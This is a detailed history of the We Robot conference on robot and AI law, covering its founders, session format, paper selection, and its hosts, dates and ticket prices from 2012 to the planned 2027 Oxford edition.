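# We Robot: hosts, dates, organisers and themes of the robotics law conference since 2012

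## What We Robot is and how it works

We Robot is an annual peer-reviewed conference on the law and policy of robots and artificial intelligence. It first met in April 2012 at the University of Miami School of Law in Coral Gables, Florida. The host, usually a law school, changes from year to year. The 2026 edition, in Berlin, was the fourteenth. Lawyers, engineers, philosophers and regulators attend, and they spend two days, mostly in one room, debating papers they are expected to have read beforehand. Someone other than the author summarises and criticises each paper, and then the audience discusses it.

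### Purpose and timing

Ryan Calo, then a researcher at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, published the first call for papers, *We Robot*, on its website in November 2011. The organisers wanted people who design, build and deploy robots to talk with people who shape the laws and institutions that robots will encounter. A. Michael Froomkin, the Miami law professor who chaired the first programme committee, described the two groups in the University of Miami's *We Robot 2012 Conference arrives at Miami Law* (2012) as "people who make the robots and those who make the rules".

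The topics in the call included responsibility for robots with emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed directly, and liability when a robotic limb acts on its wearer's unconscious command. The call also covered privacy in data that a robot collects while doing something else, and automated systems that practise law or medicine without a licence. The organisers said they wanted to help set a research agenda. By the 2016 *Call for Papers*, they also hoped to inform policymakers and help design legal rules.

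The reasoning for starting We Robot in 2012 came from internet law, the field in which Froomkin had spent most of a career. "Robotics today is like the Internet was 25 years ago," Froomkin said in the Miami New Times' *We Robot 2012 Conference at UM Plans for Violent Machine Uprising* (2012), with the difference that robots can hurt people directly. The comparison rests on the claim that engineers design a technology to work, and lawyers get involved only after it has spread. By then, Froomkin said in KALW's *Keeping Robots In Line With The Law* (2014), "the standards are already baked".

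Froomkin's example was the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Froomkin argued that if "just one lawyer" had been in the room when engineers designed the system, that lawyer would have spotted the issues people have fought over ever since, while changes were still easy to make. Wendy Grossman, a journalist who has covered nearly every We Robot in her column net.wars, reported the argument in the instalment *Multiplicity* (2015). Froomkin quoted the passage with approval in a blog post, *The Rise of Robot Governance* (2015), and added that who is in the room matters about as much as anything else.

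The official press release, which Froomkin posted in *Monthly Archives* (2012), was more careful than the slogan. Froomkin said in it that early design changes would avoid some problems. Others might need a small change in the law so that useful machines could come into use, and in some cases what robots might do would conflict with policies that people value. The internet comparison applies mainly to the first group, because involving lawyers early does not remove a genuine conflict of values.

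The domain name example is a counterfactual that nobody can test, and although it gives a reason to get involved early, it doesn't show how early. David Post, an internet law scholar, raised this problem at the 2015 edition, asking when anyone should intervene in a developing technology and how they can leave it room to develop. The engineer Cindy Grimm described the same dilemma four years later, according to net.wars' *Math, monsters, and metaphors* (2019). She said that regulating too soon constrains something valuable, while regulating too late leads to years of revising laws as technical experts mock the regulators. A conference is a fairly sensible response, since early discussion is less likely to constrain a technology than early legislation. Froomkin told the Miami New Times that it was "far too early" for answers.

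### Who founded it

Sources give four different accounts of who founded We Robot. The history in the University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot* and a 2016 press release that Froomkin reposted in *Monthly Archives* (2016) credit Froomkin alone. In net.wars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026), Grossman names three co-founders, Froomkin, Calo and Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who died in August 2019. The University of Ottawa's *We Robot 2020 Virtual Edition* (2020) lists Froomkin and Calo as "Co-Creators". Kerr's colleague Michael Geist writes in *In Memoriam* (2019) that Kerr launched the first conference with Froomkin, Calo and Markus Wagner.

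The best-supported version is that Froomkin, Kerr and Calo founded We Robot together. Froomkin would gain most from the Miami version, but he rejects it. In *Ian Kerr 1965-2019* (2019), a blog post on Kerr's death, he wrote that together with Calo "the three of us founded We Robot". His account should outweigh a law school's web page about its own professor. Calo's *Third Annual Robotics and Law Conference "We Robot"* had said much the same in March 2014, reporting that the three men had put on the conference for three years, along with a programme committee. Froomkin's account is therefore unlikely to be just generosity to a dead friend. Calo's biography, Stanford CIS's *Ryan Calo*, names the same three founders and gives the date as 2011, the year of the first call rather than the first meeting.

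The two people named in connection with Ottawa are no real evidence against Kerr, because they introduced the guests at a live closing event thirteen months after he died. The organisers also gave out an award in his memory at that edition.

Whether Wagner was a founder is harder to settle. We Robot's *Speakers & Authors* for 2012 lists Froomkin as chair of the programme committee, with Calo, Kerr and Wagner, then an associate professor at Miami, as members. These are the same four people Geist names. Kerr's obituary on hpmcgarry.ca also says he launched the conference "with three colleagues", but it shares whole phrases with Geist's tribute and is hardly independent evidence. Wagner clearly helped to put on the first edition, but neither Froomkin nor Calo counts him as a founder. The Miami version is partly true, since Froomkin ran the committee and his school was the host.

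### A session, step by step

The session on a paper by Abby Everett Jaques, a philosopher at MIT, is a good example of how We Robot sessions run. It lasted one hour on the afternoon of 13 April 2019, the second day of papers at that year's conference in Miami.

According to We Robot's *Program* (2019), the organisers publish papers online a month before the conference and ask attendees to read them. The lead time varies. For 2014, they set the deadline for full papers three weeks before the meeting. Attendees who had done the reading in 2019 arrived knowing the argument of Jaques's *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019).

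Her target is the Moral Machine, an online game from researchers at the MIT Media Lab. It is based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which you must either let a runaway trolley kill five workers or divert it so that it kills one. In each of about thirteen scenarios, a self-driving car is about to crash and the player chooses who dies. The possible victims differ in number, age, sex, fitness and supposed social value, with doctors at the top and "criminals" at the bottom. Millions of people played, and the results appeared in *Nature*. Players tended to spare children, the fit and the wealthy over people who were old, overweight or homeless.

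Jaques finds many of these preferences repugnant, but her main objection is that the game presents a single driver's single choice, whereas a rule in a car's software governs every such car at once. She writes that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy", and argues that we should ask what kind of world the rule would create. If cars always swerved away from a child, even into an elderly person, children could dart around a supermarket car park in safety, but old people could no longer go shopping. If cars mounted the sidewalk to avoid anyone in the street, everybody would be better off walking in the street. If cars spared only those pedestrians who cross legally, the rule would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking. Jaques grants that hard choices will remain, but thinking about rules in this way also brings back options that the game leaves out, such as guardrails and clear sightlines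 at crossings.

At the session, the discussant, in this case Jason Millar, speaks first, summarising the paper and making a few critical points. Calo's 2011 call allowed ten minutes for this, and by 2018 the limit was fifteen. The author then has up to five minutes to reply, and the discussant moderates the audience's discussion for the rest of the session. Under the 2018 limits, an hour's slot leaves at least forty minutes for the audience. In the programme of the first conference, We Robot (2012), a paper had seventy-five minutes, which left an hour for the audience.

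Grossman, who attended in 2019, described a rare moment of near-universal agreement on the trolley problem. The roboticist Robin Murphy had "been longing for the trolley problem to die". Jaques was milder, saying that philosophers have to take responsibility for what happens when they leave their tools lying around.

Froomkin argued in a 2016 blog post that skipping the author's talk makes for a much more substantive session, though it works better if people have read the paper. This is an organiser's judgement, and nobody seems to have tested it. One obvious risk is that an author with a careless discussant has only five minutes to correct any mistakes. The format also doesn't cover the whole programme. The 2019 edition had ten papers with discussants and two ninety-minute panels, each with a moderator instead.

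### How the committee chooses papers

Authors apply with an abstract, which in most years has run to between one and three pages. For the 2018 edition, abstracts were due by 6 November 2017, the committee replied on 11 December, and full papers were due on 1 March. We Robot described itself as "peer-reviewed" on its 2026 website, but the committee's review decides who gets a slot based on the short proposal. The full paper is critiqued later, in public.

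At first, the committee could see who had submitted each proposal. The organisers announced a move to anonymous review in the 2016 call, and they also promised selection "on a blind basis" in the 2018 call.

The committee's members now come from a wider range of fields. All four members the organisers marked in 2012 worked in law schools. William Smart, a roboticist who co-wrote the first paper on that year's programme, appears on the same page only as a speaker. The 2014 biographies in We Robot's *William Smart* (2013) include Smart and Leila Takayama, a researcher at Google's experimental lab. Smart was still on the committee in 2023, when Boston University listed twelve members, including the roboticists Laurel Riek and Howard Chizeck. The 2026 Berlin committee had twenty-five members from law, computing, philosophy and government.

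We Robot accepted 25 percent of submissions in 2014, according to Calo, who thought this compared well with the strongest conferences in computer science and electrical engineering. The figure covers only one year, and Calo didn't give the number of submissions. The rate partly reflects the timetable, because a conference that runs its sessions one after another has room for only about a dozen papers in two days.

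For 2018 the organisers announced two $2,000 prizes, one for the best paper overall and one for the best paper by an early-career academic, defined as someone in a full-time post with less than three years of teaching experience. Late papers could not win, presumably because everyone was expected to read the papers beforehand. The organisers also offered presenters and discussants travel money, generally up to $785 each.

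### Posters, demonstrations and the workshop day

Work that is too new or too rough for a full session can be presented as a poster. The organisers introduced posters in 2016, asking for a description of up to 400 words and accepting proposals until about three weeks before the meeting. Each poster's author got one minute to address the whole conference in what the organisers called a lightning round. By 2019, posters outnumbered papers fourteen to ten.

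Unlike papers, demonstrations are presented by the people who built the thing, and a plain description is enough. The 2011 call described them as works-in-progress presentations. By 2016 the organisers were adding "Bring your robot if you can!" For 2014 Calo advertised a demonstration by a University of Washington roboticist whose lab had built the surgical robot in the film *Ender's Game*.

The pre-conference workshop introduces attendees to fields other than their own, because a lawyer who cannot follow the engineering, or an engineer who knows no tort law, will get little out of forty minutes of open discussion at the main conference. In 2016, four sessions on the day before the papers covered the legal, social, technical and financial sides of robotics. Smart ran the technical session and, according to Grossman, used attendees in formation to show why it is so difficult to get a robot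 to do anything. The 2019 workshop kept the introductions to technology and law and added economics, advocacy and Japanese robotics policy.

### Three kinds of record

The history of the conference comes from three kinds of record. Hosts' own pages are the best source for places and dates but are less reliable on who deserves credit, as the founding story shows. Printed programmes list the planned subjects and speakers, but plans could change. The 2012 programme dates from twelve days before the meeting, and in 2019 the organisers swapped two panels between days in the final week. Accounts by attendees and by the editors of the later *Robot Law* books can confirm what took place. Grossman calls her columns personal impressions, though, and she missed 2014 and makes occasional mistakes. In 2019 she credited Hideyuki Matsumi with the idea of registering robots on the model of Japan's family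 register, but the programme lists Colin Jones as the paper's author and Matsumi as its discussant. This is an easy mistake to make because discussants present the papers at We Robot.

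## Hosts and dates from 2012 to 2019

The first eight editions of We Robot took place at four American law schools, always in spring. The dates below are for the paper presentations, with any workshop day in brackets.

| No. | Dates | Host | City | Chair or lead organisers | Price of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21–22 April 2012 | University of Miami School of Law | Coral Gables, Florida | A. Michael Froomkin | Free |
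| 2 | 8–9 April 2013 | Stanford Law School | Stanford, California | Ryan Calo | Unknown |
| 3 | 4–5 April 2014 | University of Miami School of Law | Coral Gables | Froomkin | Free |
| 4 | 10–11 April 2015 | University of Washington School of Law | Seattle | Calo, with Howard Chizeck as co-organiser | Free |
| 5 | 1–2 April 2016 (31 March) | University of Miami School of Law | Coral Gables | Froomkin | $159; academics $99; Miami faculty and students $35 |
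| 6 | 31 March–1 April 2017 (30 March) | Yale Law School, through its Information Society Project | New Haven, Connecticut | Unknown | Free |
| 7 | 13–14 April 2018 (12 April) | Stanford Law School | Stanford | Unknown | $495; academics and government $95; students $45; workshop day $65 |
| 8 | 12–13 April 2019 (11 April) | University of Miami School of Law | Coral Gables | Unknown | $149, or $99 early; academics $99; students and Miami faculty $35; workshop day $45 |

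The sources agree on the hosts. We Robot's *Past Conferences*, from the 2016 website, lists four hosts for 2012 to 2015, and the organisers named the same schools, plus Yale, in their call for 2018. The organisers advertised the 2016 edition as 1–2 April, leaving out the workshop day, but included that day in the dates they advertised for 2018 and 2019. Those two editions therefore look a day longer than 2016, although all three had one day of workshops and two of papers.

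### Two-day meetings, 2012 to 2015

The 2012 edition, "Setting the Agenda", took place over a weekend in Coral Gables and was open to anyone. Laurie Silvers, a University of Miami trustee and co-founder of the Sci-Fi Channel, spoke as its sponsor. Froomkin's professorship carries her name. Over lunch on the Sunday, Froomkin led a break-out session on "The Future of We Robot". The programme listed his partner as the "Committee of the Whole", a parliamentary term for a committee of everyone present. The organisers had apparently not settled what should come next and were willing to ask the attendees. A second edition followed within a year, on the other side of the country.

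That edition, "Getting Down to Business", met at Stanford on a Monday and Tuesday. Calo and his committee focused it on the immediate commercial prospects of robotics, and the topics included intellectual property, tort liability, legal ethics and "privacy by design". The sponsors were two Stanford centres, Microsoft, the law firm Ropes & Gray and AUVSI, a trade association for the drone and robotics industry.

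Calo's programme also included an industry roundtable, moderated by Steve Henn of the broadcaster NPR. The speakers were Chris Mailey of AUVSI, Dan Siciliano of Stanford and Leila Takayama, then at the robotics company Willow Garage. The committee also promised a guest appearance by a producer of the cartoon *Futurama*. Robohub, a robotics news site, streamed the sessions for people who could not get to California. The record doesn't include an admission price. The committee told latecomers that space remained and that they should check in at the registration desk, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that admission was free.

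In 2014 the conference returned to Miami with the subtitle "Risks & Opportunities" (RoboticsTomorrow, *We Robot 2014 to be Held in Coral Gables, Florida*, 2014). It moved from the law school to the university's Newman Alumni Center, and from its earlier days to Friday and Saturday. The paper sessions stayed on those days for the rest of the decade. Tickets were still free, but seats were limited.

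The programme for We Robot 2014, the conference's third year, lists two simultaneous demonstrations on the Friday afternoon, although sessions normally ran one at a time. One was by Howard Chizeck of the University of Washington, who helped organise the next conference. After the demonstrations, William Smart gave the audience a half-hour quiz titled "So, What do YOU think a robot is?"

Calo was by then a law professor at the University of Washington and co-director of its Tech Policy Lab. Robohub's *#WeRobot 2015 on now in Seattle* (2015) names him as chair of the 2015 conference. Wendy Grossman called Froomkin and Calo "co-chairs" in her column that year, but this was probably loose wording, since the conference had a single chair in 2013, 2014 and 2016.

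Entry was free and open to the public, with advance registration, according to the University of Washington's *R2-D2 to driverless cars* (2015). The organisers tried harder than before to interest people outside the field. Tony Dyson, who built R2-D2 for *Star Wars*, gave a keynote lecture on the Friday evening, and the university's laboratories showed their robots. In the call for papers, posted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the committee said it was particularly interested in "solutions", meaning projects with a moral or practical thesis that would help resolve a problem.

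### Workshops and tickets, 2016 to 2019

The 2016 edition in Miami was the first with a workshop day and the first with a known price. We Robot's *Registration* (2016) limited registration to 150 people, plus some seats for Miami faculty and students. Froomkin exempted discussants and authors with accepted papers from the fee. In a blog post, *We Robot Starts Thursday* (2016), he also offered free entry to student readers who could give him a good reason. The Florida Bar approved the conference for 25 credits of continuing legal education, which lawyers must keep up to stay in practice.

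The workshops took place at the law school on Thursday 31 March, before everyone moved to the Alumni Center. According to the programme (We Robot, 2016), each of the four sessions lasted ninety minutes and had one organiser. The organisers were Smart, Siciliano, law professor Woodrow Hartzog and Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab. The sessions ran one after another, so a newcomer could attend them all.

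At lunch the next day, the organisers launched *Robot Law* and raffled copies. Calo, Froomkin and Ian Kerr had edited the collection, mostly from papers given at earlier editions of the conference. The organisers thanked eight sponsors that year, including Stanford's Rock Center for Corporate Governance and Washington's Tech Policy Lab. Stanford and Washington were the only universities that had hosted We Robot away from Miami before it returned there.

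Yale Law School's Information Society Project, which studies what new information technologies mean for law and society, hosted the conference in 2017. Admission was free again, according to a notice from the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities. In their call for papers, the organisers repeated the 2015 request for "solutions" almost word for word. They also encouraged papers on how officials, judges and citizens think of robots, and how those ideas affect law and policy.

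The Thursday workshop in 2017 had an unusual purpose. Brown University's Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative ran it in Providence, Rhode Island, about ninety minutes from New Haven by car or train. Participants were to discuss papers chosen for a special section of the journal *Behavioral Science & Policy*. It was a research meeting and would have been of limited use to a lawyer who wanted to know how a sensor works.

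Froomkin missed the Yale edition because he was ill, his first absence from the conference. He withdrew a paper and watched the live stream, which he thought was very good, though he missed the hallway conversations. Four law students from the University of Ottawa drove eight hours to attend, as one of them wrote for the university's Centre for Law, Technology and Society (2017).

The 2018 edition at Stanford, "Bits and Bones", was by far the most expensive of the eight at full price. We Robot's *Rates and Registration* lists a general ticket at $495, more than three times the 2016 price. Full-time academics paid $95, slightly less than two years earlier, as did government employees. The increase therefore fell on company staff and lawyers in private practice, many of whom could presumably charge it to an employer. But $495 was a real obstacle for an independent engineer or a small start-up,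 which gave the organisers some reason to worry, since the conference exists to bring in people who build robots. The general price fell to $149 when the conference returned to Miami.

Stanford also loosened the format. We Robot's *Agenda* (2018) lists four papers sharing a one-hour "lightning round" on the Friday, with two discussants. On the Saturday the organisers set aside four half-hour slots for small-group demonstrations. The optional Thursday had a sceptical tone, with three main sessions on what law and policy can realistically do, the reality of sensors and machine learning, and the realities of the market. Attendees then split up to discuss automated vehicles, drones or manipulative AI.

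We Robot returned to the Alumni Center in Coral Gables in 2019, offering free registration to poster presenters and a $500 prize for the best poster. University of Miami's *We Robot 2019 April 11* (2018) put the share of proposals accepted for the main programme at roughly 15 percent, compared with 25 percent in 2014, but again did not give the number of proposals.

Attendance had probably grown too. In AI and Faith's *WeRobot 2019* (2019), Tim Weinhold, who was there, reported "a couple hundred" people. That is above the 2016 limit of 150, but the limit excluded the extra Miami seats and Weinhold's figure was an impression, so the growth may have been small.

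We Robot's 2019 workshop day had six one-hour sessions, followed by an evening of robot trivia. The teaching time was the same as in 2016, but the organisers divided it among more subjects and more people. Four people led the sessions in 2016. By a count of the names in the programmes, eleven led them in 2018, and seventeen led or moderated them in 2019. The newcomers included economists from New York University and a campaigner from the American Civil Liberties Union.

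Only Smart and Hartzog took part in all three of these workshops. Kristen Thomasen, who taught in 2018 and 2019, had presented a paper at the first conference while she was a law student at Ottawa.

### Committees and home institutions

Full lists of the programme committee are available only for the first three editions. The original 2012 committee consisted of four law scholars. By 2013 Markus Wagner had left and Siciliano, Smart and Takayama had joined, adding a roboticist and someone from industry.

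The biographies in We Robot (2013) show the same six people on the committee for 2014, with Froomkin as chair again. The seventh member was Holly Yanco, a computer scientist who directs the robotics laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Lowell. Robohub's *Call for papers we robot 2014* lists the same seven names.

The only known organisers for 2015 and 2016 are the chairs and Chizeck, who co-organised the Seattle conference. The available records contain no committee list or named chair for 2017, 2018 or 2019. The 2016 and 2018 We Robot websites both had an "Organizers" menu entry, so the missing names were probably public at the time. Froomkin spoke for the conference when the University of Miami announced the 2019 edition, but the university introduced him only as the founder and did not say whether he chaired it.

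Five of the eight editions met at a founder's university: Miami, where Froomkin taught, hosted four, and Washington, Calo's university, hosted one. Stanford, where Siciliano worked, hosted two. He was on the committee for the 2013 edition there, and in 2018 he was a discussant and helped to lead the workshops, though no surviving list shows whether he was also on that year's committee. Calo had also worked at Stanford, but he had moved to Washington by the time he chaired the 2013 edition.

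Yale is the exception, since no founder or known committee member worked there, but people involved in the conference had ties to its Information Society Project. Froomkin's 2012 biography on the We Robot website describes him as a non-resident fellow of the project, and Calo was an affiliate scholar there by 2016. Rebecca Crootof, a resident fellow of the project, had been a discussant in Miami the year before Yale hosted.

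Every host in these years already had someone with a stake in the conference, probably for practical reasons. An edition needs rooms, staff and sponsors, which are much easier to get at a university where one of the organisers works or at least has friends. Of the three founders, only Kerr had not yet had the conference at his own university, Ottawa.

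## Online editions, a skipped year and the move to Europe, 2020 to 2027

We Robot met six times between 2020 and 2026, twice online, and the next edition is due in Oxford in April 2027. As before, the dates are for the paper presentations, with any workshop day in brackets.

| No. | Dates | Host | City | Chair or lead organisers | Price of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 22–25 September 2020 | University of Ottawa, Centre for Law, Technology and Society | Online (planned for Ottawa) | Florian Martin-Bariteau, Jason Millar, Katie Szilagyi | Free |
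| 10 | 24–25 September 2021 (23 September) | University of Miami School of Law | Online (planned for Coral Gables) | A. Michael Froomkin | $49; workshop day $25; students and Miami faculty $25 for all three days |
| 11 | 15–16 September 2022 (14 September) | University of Washington School of Law and Tech Policy Lab | Seattle | Ryan Calo | $25; $70 with dinner |
| 12 | 29–30 September 2023 (28 September) | Boston University School of Law, with the MIT Media Lab | Boston | Unknown | Unknown |
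| None | 17 October 2024 (We Robot Europe) | RAILS | Berlin | RAILS | Unknown |
| 13 | 4–5 April 2025 (3 April) | University of Windsor Faculty of Law | Windsor, Ontario | Kristen Thomasen | Unknown |
| 14 | 24–25 April 2026 (23 April) | RAILS | Berlin | Unknown | €250; students €100 |
| 15 | 23–24 April 2027 (22 April), planned | Institute for Ethics in AI, University of Oxford | Oxford | Keri Grieman | Unknown |

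### Ottawa, 2020: recorded sessions

The ninth edition was due to meet at the University of Ottawa, Ian Kerr's university. The organisers planned a workshop on 2 April 2020 and papers on the next two days, and they expected about 200 people. The programme also included the first Ian R. Kerr Memorial Lecture, on the evening of 1 April. The university's *Registration rates* lists a general ticket at CA$300. The International Development Research Centre, a Canadian government agency, was to pay for about eight researchers from the Global South to attend.

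Because of the pandemic, the organisers refunded everyone and moved the conference online, free of charge, to 22–25 September. Wendy Grossman explained the design in net.wars' *The zero on the phone* (2020). The chairs had set out to make the conference more international, and their authors and discussants were spread over too many time zones for it to be reasonable to ask them all to keep Ottawa's hours.

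The organisers spent the summer recording each discussant in conversation with the author. Most of the videos ran for 30 minutes, according to the University of Ottawa's *WeRobot Heads North!*. From 23 to 25 September the organisers released four sessions a day on YouTube, two hours apart, each with its own Twitter hashtag. Viewers could comment on YouTube or Twitter.

Only three events were live. The co-chairs hosted a launch on the first evening and a closing event on the last. In between, Calo and Sue Glueck, who later joined the programme committee, held a virtual happy hour. The University of Ottawa asked guests to bring a drink and an original haiku about robot law.

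The online edition kept almost all the papers from the April timetable, with twelve sessions instead of thirteen. It left out the workshop day and a prototype robot that was supposed to come from Switzerland.

At the closing event, the programme committee presented the first Ian R. Kerr Robotnik Memorial Award, for the best paper by an emerging scholar. A co-written paper was eligible if its first author was an emerging scholar. The 2018 edition had offered a similar early-career prize, but the Kerr award became a regular part of the conference.

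### Miami, 2021: live sessions online

In their call, the organisers of the 2021 edition planned an in-person event in Coral Gables with a virtual option, and they later told people that a "fully in-person conference" was on track. On 16 August, 38 days before the workshop, Froomkin, who chaired the edition, announced that safety concerns had forced it online. Full papers were due that same day, so the change came too late to affect what people wrote, though there was still time to rework the sessions.

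Froomkin assured attendees in *We Robot 2021 Will Be Virtual After All* (2021) that "We're not changing the format," and the timetable confirms this. The conference ran live on Whova, a commercial platform for online events. Papers outside the panels kept their usual hour, with live audience questions. The organisers asked people to watch recorded demonstrations in advance, and the presenters answered questions live during the breaks.

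The workshop day came back, with an introduction to the technology, an exercise in drafting laws for robots, and robot trivia. The virtual conference dinner consisted of meet-ups on Whova and a slide show of pictures from ten years of We Robot. Guests at the poster session had to supply their own drinks, according to the We Robot (2021) timetable.

The online Ottawa edition kept the discussant's critique and the author's reply but lost the live discussion with the audience. Comments under a YouTube video are a poor substitute because the author might not be there to answer them. The online Miami edition kept the live discussion but ran on US Eastern time, so the first paper began at 10 a.m. in Florida, which was 11 p.m. in Japan.

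Miami's version was closer to an ordinary We Robot. Grossman, who had attended in 2020, commented under Froomkin's announcement that Zoom rooms would have allowed "a lot more interaction" in 2020. She was just as critical of software that imitates a conference hall, which she found "more interface than interaction". After the 2021 workshop day, the organisers reported a healthy "back-channel discussion" in Whova, though they were assessing their own event. Miami also recorded its live discussions, so people who missed them could catch up, which had been the main attraction of Ottawa's approach.

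Froomkin said the conference accepted less than 15 percent of submissions. The Kerr award, now worth $500 plus travel support for the next edition, went to Annie Brett for a paper on robots in the ocean. Maria P. Angel won the prize for best poster and returned in 2023 with a full paper.

### Seattle and Boston, 2022 and 2023

The conference met in person again in September 2022, in Seattle. Calo chaired a programme committee of ten, including four roboticists: Howard Chizeck, Robin Murphy, Laurel Riek and William Smart. The workshop took place at the Pacific Science Center, a science museum. A ticket cost $25 with or without the workshop, according to the University of Washington School of Law's *Coming This Fall* (2022), although the Tech Policy Lab (2022) said prices would rise after 15 August. The $25 ticket is the lowest general price known for any edition that charged. GeekWire, a Seattle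 technology news site, reported that people could also attend online.

Boston University School of Law and the MIT Media Lab co-hosted the 2023 edition. The call for papers placed the workshop at the Media Lab, but the final agenda in Boston University School of Law's *We Robot 2023* (2023) put it at the Boston Dynamics AI Institute, a robotics research laboratory in Cambridge. Kate Darling and the roboticist Marc Raibert opened the day. Smart had people pretend to be robots, as he had in 2016, but this time he also had a real robot. Over lunch, attendees could play a game about competing to launch a robot delivery company. Afterwards, up to forty people could take a bus to Waltham for a demonstration.

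By 2023, Murphy had left the committee and Ifeoma Ajunwa, Anne Washington and Woodrow Hartzog had joined. Boston University did not name a chair. Hartzog was the only member who taught there, and Darling, of MIT, took questions about the workshop, so they were probably the main local organisers.

### What happened in 2024

The records for 2024 appear to conflict. The University of Miami School of Law includes "We Robot Europe" for that year in its list of past conferences. But Grossman writes in her net.wars history that the organisers skipped the year to return the conference to April, when it was held before the pandemic pushed it to September.

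The organisers waited eighteen months after Boston to hold the next edition, which makes practical sense. An April 2024 edition would have come less than seven months after Boston. If its abstracts had been due in mid-November, as they were for the April 2026 edition, the deadline would have fallen about seven weeks after Boston.

We Robot Europe took place in Berlin on 17 October 2024. Leiden University's *ERC Safe & Sound Project attends WE ROBOT Europe and presents paper* (2024) describes a one-day meeting at which Mohammed Raiz Shaffique, a Leiden doctoral student, presented a draft on the use of science in EU robot policy. The *European Review of Private Law* later published a *Report on the We Robot Europe 2024*, which gives the same date and city.

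The Robotics and AI Law Society (RAILS), a German association, organised the Berlin meeting to compare American and European approaches to regulation, as a new European Parliament and Commission were starting work. In its announcement, RAILS (2024) named twelve North American scholars who were scheduled to attend. The same twelve names appear in the same order on Boston's 2023 committee list. RAILS evidently copied that list, so the announcement is weak evidence of who came to Berlin.

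The organisers' numbering shows that We Robot Europe does not count as an edition. They called 2021 the 10th annual conference, 2022 the 11th, 2023 the 12th and 2026 the 14th. If We Robot Europe had counted, 2026 would have been the 15th. The We Robot call for 2026 also lists thirteen earlier conferences and leaves out 2024. Grossman is therefore right about the series, and Miami's list is right only in that a meeting with the We Robot name took place.

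On one page of the conference website, the promoters of the 2026 edition wrote both that We Robot "returns to Berlin" and that it is "coming to Berlin for the first time". They also called it the "first full European edition" on that page, which is a better description.

There is similar confusion about the tenth anniversary. The organisers and the University of Miami's *From Robot Companions to Robot Rights to Smart Farming* (2021) called the 2021 conference the tenth anniversary. It was the tenth edition, but the first was held in April 2012, so counting by years, the anniversary fell in 2022, when GeekWire looked back on "the decade since the conference was first held".

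### Windsor, Berlin and Oxford

In 2025, We Robot was again held in April, at the University of Windsor's law school, just across the border from Detroit. Kristen Thomasen, a law professor there, hosted and chaired it. It was the first We Robot held in person in Canada. Windsor Law's *We Robot 2025* says the conference "came to Canada for the first time", but Ottawa had hosted the 2020 edition online, and Grossman counted that one as the first outside the United States.

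The Windsor workshop, held in an art museum, offered introductions to machine learning, law and robots, followed by a session called "Organizing 101: Resisting Technofascism", which the artist Marc Ngui turned into a zine. The programme differed considerably from the introductory workshops of 2016. At the end of the conference, a committee of five split the Kerr award, whose name no longer mentioned emerging scholars, between two papers, one by Clare Huntington and one by Marina Pavlovic and Katie Szilagyi.

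RAILS brought the full conference to Berlin in April 2026. The workshop began at the offices of Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that supports Wikipedia, and finished with a visit to a robot laboratory at a technical university. The paper sessions followed at bUm, an event space in the city. A regular ticket cost €250, ten times the price for the Seattle edition before allowing for the exchange rate.

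The programme committee had become much more European. Of the 25 members listed by We Robot (2026), 14 worked or had worked at European institutions. Seven of the 12 members of the Boston committee remained, including Calo, Froomkin, Hartzog and Smart. Thomasen was not a member, but RAILS thanked her as "Conference Advisor".

The association also had an older link with the conference through Michael Kolain, who had spoken at the 2022 edition in Seattle and hosted a RAILS webinar in the run-up to Berlin. As in the first eight editions, the host already had first-hand experience of the conference.

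Only four of the fifteen papers in Berlin had their own session, with an hour and a discussant each, compared with seven of eleven in Boston and seven of fourteen in Windsor. The other eleven Berlin papers shared two-hour panels, in which one discussant covered two or three papers. Panels make room for more authors, but three papers in two hours get forty minutes each, which leaves less time for discussion, the conference's main attraction.

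The 2027 edition will take place at Rhodes House in Oxford, hosted by the university's Institute for Ethics in AI. The institute's *We Robot 2027* names Keri Grieman, a research fellow in AI ethics and law, as chair. The other committee members announced so far are Ignacio Cofone, Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green and Raphaël Millière.

All four work at Oxford, and none is on any surviving list of earlier committees, although Cofone gave a paper at Windsor. A separate organising committee has not yet been named, so some of the regulars may still be involved. The University of Miami and RAILS are among the sponsors.

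Abstracts for Oxford were due on 5 October 2026. Under the We Robot rules, each person could submit at most one abstract alone and three with co-authors. The organisers asked authors to declare any use of AI in their submissions. They may run papers through AI-detection software, but have said the results will not be decisive.

### Authors who became organisers

Many of the people who ran these editions had given papers at the first one. The 2012 programme lists two papers co-written by Ian Kerr, one with Jason Millar about handing decisions to expert robots and one with Katie Szilagyi about lethal autonomous weapons. In 2020, Millar and Szilagyi co-chaired the Ottawa edition with Florian Martin-Bariteau. The University of Ottawa call for proposals, which opened in August 2019, names only Martin-Bariteau and Millar, so Szilagyi probably joined later.

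Hartzog co-wrote a 2012 paper on automated law enforcement with four others, and he sat on the committee when his law school hosted in 2023. Thomasen and Darling spoke on the same panel in 2012, Thomasen about interrogation by robots and Darling about legal rights for social robots. Thomasen later chaired the Windsor edition. Darling has been on every programme committee from 2022 to 2026 whose membership is known.

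Kerr seems to have had a lot to do with this. Two of these five wrote their first We Robot papers with him, and Thomasen was then studying at Ottawa. The award Szilagyi shared in 2025 is named after Kerr, her former co-author.

We Robot recruits its organisers from its authors, which helps explain why the discussant format has lasted through so many changes of host. It also means that committee members often compete for places on the programme. In Boston, Hartzog, Calo and Millar each wrote or co-wrote one of the eleven papers. Anonymous review reduces the risk of favouritism, but people who have read one another's work for a decade can often guess who wrote an abstract. In the calls for papers, the organisers ask authors not to show drafts to committee members, but do not explain what happens when an author is on the committee.

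### Is there a rotation?

In 2020, the University of Ottawa described the conference as returning to Miami "roughly every second year" and "generally alternating between east and west coasts". It also mentioned "successful bids" from Yale and Stanford, so hosts apply to hold the conference and any rotation is informal.

Read strictly, the description puts every host other than Miami in the west, since Miami hosts every second edition and the coasts alternate. The first five editions fit this pattern: Miami, Stanford, Miami, Seattle, Miami. Yale broke it in 2017. Ottawa, which is far inland, also broke it by following Miami with what it called "the east coast edition".

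The looser version, which kept "roughly" and "generally", fits the record better. Up to 2021, the conference never went more than three years without returning to Miami, which hosted five of the first ten editions. If Ottawa counts as eastern, the conference changed coasts in eight of its eleven moves between 2012 and 2023. The exceptions were the moves from Miami to Yale, from Miami to Ottawa and from Ottawa back to Miami.

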